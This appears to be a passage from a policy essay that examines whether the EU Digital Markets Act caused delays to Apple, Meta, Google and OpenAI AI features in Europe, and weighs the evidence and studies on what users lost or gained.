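Apple might also withhold features to put pressure on the Commission. In Tsai's *No Apple Intelligence or iPhone Mirroring in EU at Launch* (2024), the journalist Jason Snell described how this could work. The Commission ultimately serves European citizens, and Apple was telling them that the DMA would deprive them of some of Apple's best new features. The law was meant to give them more choice, but Apple could now present it as a limit. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith suspected Apple of trying to "turn users against legislators".

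The investor M.G. Siegler, a critic of the DMA, shares this view with Apple's critics. He wrote that Apple had tried the carrot and "now the sticks are coming out". In *The EU Plays Itself*, he agreed with nearly all of Thompson's argument and predicted a catastrophe for the region within ten years.

If Apple was only being careful, we would expect it to withhold obscure features as well as famous ones, launch on devices that the DMA doesn't cover, and release features in the EU once it had solved the problem, without waiting for a new law. Apple did all three. It withheld Preferred Routes in Maps, a feature too obscure for people to complain to Brussels about. It gave Apple Intelligence and Siri AI to Mac owners, and it released Live Translation without any change to the DMA.

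Caution fits less well with the rest of Apple's record. Tsai noted in 2024 that Apple had usually done the bare minimum for regulators, and that a nervous company would also have removed older features that raise the same legal question. If Apple were that afraid of a 10% fine, it would not have kept the App Store rules that led to its €500 million fine. Apple seems to weigh each risk against the money at stake. It was willing to fight for App Store commissions, but perhaps not for a European Siri.

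A company that was bargaining would announce the loss early, blame the law by name, ask for its repeal and do little work on complying. Apple did these things too. It announced the 2024 delay three months before the new iPhone software came out, although, as Betteridge pointed out, Apple Intelligence would work only in US English that year anyway. According to Tsai, Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, told the French site Numerama in June 2026 that no engineers were working on a solution for Siri AI. Tsai wondered whether Apple was counting on a legal or political way out. Apple said it no longer knew what to work on, which could also result from the uncertainty Gruber described.

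Apple may have issued its September 2025 statement mostly to tell customers why their features were late. Barczentewicz found this more plausible than an attempt to create political pressure.

Apple's defenders have a stronger reply, which is that withholding the features costs Apple sales. In September 2024 Gruber wrote, in a post that Tsai quotes, that Apple's biggest interest is selling new iPhones and that it had just withheld the features that would sell them. In iMore's *EU says Apple withholding Apple Intelligence from the EU market is anti-competitive*, the commentator Florian Mueller said it was "not plausible" that Apple was strong-arming the EU and that Apple wanted to learn what the Commission expected.

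By June 2026 Gruber was arguing almost the reverse. In a passage quoted by Tsai, he asked why Apple would build a separate Siri for the EU when its users there would hardly switch to Android, since the Commission had found fault with Android's AI too. But if customers have nowhere to go, Apple loses little by withholding features and can easily threaten to do so. Tsai drew this conclusion and wrote that EU customers might serve as "a bargaining chip".

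The pressure seems to have reached Brussels. A news report quoted by Gruber (2026) describes a fierce backlash over Siri AI and hundreds of emails from consumers who accused the Commission of depriving Europeans of new technology. That is a small number for a union of some 450 million people, and the emails show the announcement's effect, which may differ from what Apple intended.

The two motives are compatible, and Apple probably had both. Legal risk and the burden of sharing explain why it withheld these particular features on these devices. Bargaining better explains the timing and tone of its announcements, and perhaps why it stopped work in June. Once Apple had decided to wait, blaming the law had no added downside. Vestager's remark could be true even if Apple had no secret plan, because a company can sincerely worry about security and also enjoy having no competitors.

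### How the companies used the cases

Meta was the first of the two to campaign publicly. In August 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Spotify's Daniel Ek published a joint appeal for clearer European rules on AI. In September, Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and other firms published an open letter asking for quick and consistent decisions on which European data they could use to train AI. These companies don't form one camp, however. Spotify sided with Meta on training data, but the Commission had recently fined Apple for hindering Spotify.

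The Commission moved some way towards Meta's position. In November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which would confirm in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. Meta had already been training on Europeans' posts for almost six months, so it did not need the proposal to start.

In its submission of September 2025, Apple asked the EU to repeal the DMA. If the EU would not, Apple wanted changes that included requiring the enforcer to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity agencies in decisions that affect their fields. The Commission published its review on 28 April 2026, six weeks before the Siri AI announcement, and concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. Euronews (2026) observed that the 83-page working document behind the review did not appear to rest on hard economic figures or a quantified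 comparison of costs and benefits. That gives the Commission little basis for telling Europeans that what they gained was worth the features they missed.

The DMA may soon cover more of Apple's business. The European Commission said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, which could bring Siri itself under the law. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, considered even this too timid and called the review a missed opportunity on AI.

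## Did the law cause the delays, and how much did Europeans lose?

The DMA delayed a product only if Europeans would have received it sooner without the law. The five months that EU iPhone owners waited for Apple Intelligence are therefore an upper limit on the delay the law caused. They might have waited for some of that time anyway, because Apple was still adding languages or because AI products often reach Europe late. Comparing the iPhone in the EU with other devices, countries, companies and dates can help show how much of the delay was due to the DMA.

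### Macs and iPhones

Apple released Apple Intelligence and Siri AI on Macs in the EU on the same day as elsewhere, but withheld them from iPhones there. The company, the customers and the languages were the same, and the GDPR and the AI Act apply to both devices, but the DMA's interoperability duty covers iOS and not macOS. This is strong evidence that the DMA affected Apple's decision.

The Mac weakens Apple's security argument, though. People can install Mac software from anywhere, and a Mac app can record the screen and operate other programs if the user allows it. A rival's assistant on a Mac can already do much of what Apple calls too dangerous on an iPhone, often with the same messages and photos, because Apple syncs them between the two devices.

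Apple could reply that a phone is different because people carry it everywhere, pay with it, and trust it because Apple keeps apps apart. On the Mac, Apple also sets the terms of access itself and can tighten them as soon as someone discovers an attack. That is a fair reply, but it supports stricter conditions on the phone more than refusing access altogether.

The comparison can't show whether the duty made a launch impossible or only unattractive. Apple would have done the same thing in either case.

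### Britain, China and Japan

The obvious comparison for Meta is Britain, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR. Meta paused its AI training in both places in June 2024. In September it announced that it would restart in Britain, about eight months before training began in the EU. Meta AI reached Britain in October 2024, 13 months after the American launch, and the EU in March 2025, 18 months after it.

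The text of the law can't explain those extra five months. Some of the delay probably came from the regulators, since Britain's regulator could decide alone while Ireland's asked the board of European authorities for an opinion. Translation may have added to the delay, because the EU version launched in six languages. Meta AI was already nine months late in Europe when the Irish regulator asked for a pause.

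Data protection law explains the exclusion from multimodal Llama even less well, since developers in Britain and Norway could use the model.

Apple Intelligence was also missing from iPhones in mainland China, where companies need official approval before they offer generative AI to the public. So Apple was prepared to leave another very large market without its main new feature. But we can't use China to estimate how soon Apple would have launched in an unregulated Europe, because regulation was the obstacle in China too.

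Japan is a better test because, as the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) notes, it has its own law against unfair practices by digital platforms. That law also requires equal access to operating-system functions, but it lets companies limit that access for security or privacy reasons. Apple still scheduled a Japanese version of Siri AI for October 2026. This fits the idea that Apple objects to the Commission's narrow reading of the "integrity" exception more than to sharing access. But this is only one launch, and Apple may just expect gentler enforcement in Japan.

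### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google has the same duty on Android that Apple has on iOS, and it kept Gemini on European phones, so the duty alone doesn't keep an assistant off the market.

Some of Google's AI features have still been late. The Brazilian research institute ITS Rio gives an estimated delay of nine months for AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results. In July 2026 Google expanded Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a person's browser and saved passwords to do tasks for them, to more than 160 countries. It left out Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Google gave no reason, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026). Europeans pay the same subscription prices without getting Spark, though they did get new voice tools and an image editor.

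On 3 December, Simons (2026) reported in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that the feature, which Google now calls Tasks, was coming to 184 more markets but not to Europe. Simons suspects that privacy rules are the reason. A Google vice-president said only that the company hoped to enable it for Europe next.

OpenAI isn't a gatekeeper, so the DMA puts no duties on it. It still brought ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to the EU about four weeks late in autumn 2024 and its video generator Sora almost three months late that winter. Microsoft does have the interoperability duty, because of Windows. In April 2025 it released Recall, which lets people search pictures of what they have done on their PC, and told Europeans to expect it later that year.

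Europeans evidently wait for AI products even when the DMA is not involved. Google withheld Spark, and OpenAI withheld Sora, from Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU. The DMA doesn't apply in Britain or Switzerland, so it can't be the main reason. Data protection law is a more likely reason. But Apple withheld its features from EU iPhones while offering them in Britain, which suggests the DMA was the reason.

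Google appealed to the EU's General Court against the Commission's July 2026 order to open Android and a second order to share search data. It argued that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports. Apple has raised similar objections and appealed its two specification decisions, but it withheld Siri AI from the EU, whereas Gemini was available there when Google appealed.

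But Google would have had to take away an assistant that people already used, and it is not obviously more willing to share. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) counts how often each company has opened a function after a rival asked for it. According to the companies' 2026 compliance reports, Apple had released solutions for 22 requests and Google for none. Microsoft had released seven solutions and also opened the Copilot button on PCs to rival services.

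### Did Europeans have to wait for their languages anyway?

The update that brought Apple Intelligence to EU iPhones in March 2025 was also the first one in French, German, Italian and Spanish.

Someone in Munich who wanted Apple Intelligence in German got it on the same day as someone in Zurich, where the DMA doesn't apply, so the law didn't delay it for them. Someone in Munich who was willing to use it in English lost five months. Irish iPhone owners have the strongest complaint, because Apple added Irish English in December 2024 but they still had to wait until the end of March.

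Germany, Austria, France, Italy and Spain have about 270 million of the EU's 450 million people. For most of them, the time Apple needed to add their language explains much or all of the wait, unless they would have used the English version. Apple still did not support Polish or Greek in March. Apple may have scheduled the languages to match a legal delay, but it added Japanese and Korean in the same update, which suggests an ordinary worldwide schedule.

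Apple launched Live Translation with French, German and Spanish in September 2025 and withheld it only in the EU, so a lack of language support doesn't explain the three-month wait there. This is the clearest case of a delay due to the DMA, and the shortest of those that have ended.

Siri AI, like Apple Intelligence, began in English only, but its rollout then differed. Apple scheduled French, Spanish and Portuguese for October 2026, and EU iPhones still did not have Siri AI in December. The delay therefore began in September for English speakers and only in October for French and Spanish speakers.

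### How much did iPhone owners and developers lose?

According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), 60% of EU users have an Android device. That leaves about 40% with an iPhone, or roughly 160 million people if nine in ten Europeans have a smartphone. But in 2024 Apple Intelligence ran only on the iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 16 models. If one iPhone owner in eight had a suitable phone, and half of those would have used Apple Intelligence in English, then 10 million people each lost five months of use.

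If the feature was worth one euro a month to each of them, the total loss was €50 million, or about 11 cents per EU resident. The shares and the price are guesses, and the result could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, the estimated loss is much smaller than the phrase "450 million Europeans without AI" suggests.

It seems reasonable to place a low value on the 2024 features because substitutes were easy to find. An iPhone owner in the EU could install ChatGPT or Gemini and use it to rewrite a letter or summarise a document. These apps were less convenient than tools built into the phone, but they did much the same things.

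Siri AI is harder to replace because it can read what is on the phone and operate other apps, which a rival's ordinary app can't do on an iPhone. The people who miss Siri AI most would have to buy a different phone to get a close substitute, so each month of this delay probably hurts them more than a month of delay did in 2024. The interoperability duty is supposed to solve this lack of a substitute.

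Developers whom Meta's licence excluded also lost out, but they had other free models. The French company Mistral had released Pixtral, which handles images and text, two weeks before Llama 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL was also available. The developers' loss was the difference between Llama and the next best model, plus the cost of switching for companies that had already built on Llama's text models.

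ITS Rio cites a survey by an industry association for app developers, in which nearly 60% of small technology firms reported delayed access to AI tools compared with other regions, and 45% reported higher costs. The 60% includes firms that called their delay minor, and some respondents were British, so the figure does not measure the effect of EU law.

### Studies of the DMA's effect on users

The best study of users concerns Google Maps, not AI. In January 2024 Google stopped letting people in the EU click on the map in its desktop search results, so that it would no longer favour its own map service. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, published in *Marketing Science* and funded by France's national research agency, compared 25 EU countries with 27 others before and after the change. This comparison removes the effect of trends common to both groups.

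Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% in the EU, but total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and Bing Maps and other rivals saw no clear gain. People took an extra step to reach the same site, a small inconvenience with almost no benefit to competition. The law required a change, but Google, like Apple, decided what users would see. According to the study, Google could have displayed rival maps or offered a choice screen instead.

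Surveys report more damage, but their evidence is weaker. *Most Europeans Find Online Experience Worse Under DMA, Consumer Survey Reveals* (2025) describes a survey of 5,000 people in 20 EU countries commissioned by CCIA, a technology industry association. Two-thirds said they now needed more clicks or more complex search terms, and over 40% said they would in theory pay to get the old services back. *What About Us?* (2025), a study by the think tank ECIPE, reports that 39% of 3,500 people in seven Central and Eastern European countries found everyday online tasks more cumbersome. Industry partners supported the study, though ECIPE says they had no influence on the findings. Respondents can report that using the internet has become more annoying, but they can hardly know how much of this is due to the DMA.

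The largest estimate, from a report launched at a CCIA conference, is that businesses across the European economy lose €114 billion a year in turnover, for example from less personalised services. Lost turnover doesn't measure harm to users, because people can spend the money elsewhere. The report also starts counting losses in May 2023, ten months before gatekeepers had to comply with the main duties.

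A study that Apple commissioned, according to MacRumors, found no drop in app prices under the DMA, so developers kept what they saved in commission. The Washington Examiner's *EU regulation fails to provide economic benefits for consumers, study shows* reports that these savings came to €20.1 million over three months, and that more than 86% went to developers outside the EU.

None of these studies measures what Europeans lost when Apple or Meta withheld AI.

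### What the interoperability duty is meant to give people

The economist Fiona Scott Morton, a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, makes the fullest case for the duty in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026). People usually carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it loses them as customers. Scott Morton argues that an assistant needs four things from the operating system: a way for the user to call it, knowledge of what the user is doing, the ability to act in other apps, and access to the phone's computing resources. A rival that lacks even one of these is a worse product, however good its model is, and on Android Google had reserved important functions of all four kinds for Gemini.

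She fears a repeat of what happened in web search, where Google paid Apple and phone makers to be the default and rivals never got enough users to improve. If the same happens with assistants, Europeans could lose years of competition, which would hurt them far more than a delayed Siri. Equal access might also bring them new assistants and encourage investors to fund European AI companies, since a start-up could reach every Android phone in the EU without special treatment from Google.

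She answers Apple's privacy argument with three points: users themselves ask for an assistant that reads their email, Apple already lets Google supply the model behind Siri, and Apple can set standards for third parties. She overstates her case when she says this "effectively demolishes the privacy argument". By her own account, Apple says it will keep personal data from moving to the cloud and discard it after use, which is very different from giving an outside company direct access to the phone. Her point about standards is the best of the three because it offers a way to reduce the risk without excluding every rival.

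Her paper contains no estimate of how many people would switch assistants or how much they would gain. It also discusses the Commission's April 2026 draft, which gave rivals more than the final decision does. Wolters Kluwer found that the Commission had dropped one of the draft's thirteen features, proactive suggestions, and moved most deadlines from early 2027 to August 2027. The deadline for custom wake words is August 2028. Google may also run the certification for the most sensitive features itself, so it can decide whether its rivals qualify, although they can appeal.

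The Google Maps study suggests that people may not switch even when a rival is available. The evidence on browsers is more encouraging. Daily users of Firefox on iPhones doubled in Germany and France after Apple had to show a choice screen, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Commission's staff document. Unlike Google's change to Maps, the screen put the alternatives in front of people. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse to let the company combine their data across services, according to the same document. People use some of the choices the DMA gives them, and a complete account would have to weigh this against the missing features.

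### The delays nobody announced

Apple's and Meta's announcements are a poor sample for estimating the cost of regulation. We know about these cases because the companies named the law and wanted people to hear about it. Google didn't say why Spark was missing, and a small company that skips Europe may not mention it. Some products are never built because a founder sees the rules and builds something else.

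The sample also leaves out products that arrived on time. Google's image editor reached Europe without a dispute, so nobody cites it in arguments about regulation. A list of famous delays makes the typical wait look longer than it is, even if Europeans lost more in total than the list suggests.

Benefits are even harder to notice. If a European developer wins customers because Llama is unavailable, or a headphone maker sells more because iOS now pairs with its products, the gain appears in that company's sales and nobody connects it with the law. Some of these gains only move money from one company to another, but better headphones or a better assistant would also benefit users.

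A better estimate would start with a list of every AI feature that a set of companies released over several years and the date each one reached each country. Researchers could then compare gatekeepers with other companies, and the EU with Britain and Switzerland, before and after March 2024. This would be tedious but feasible, since release dates are mostly public, though it would still miss products that nobody built.
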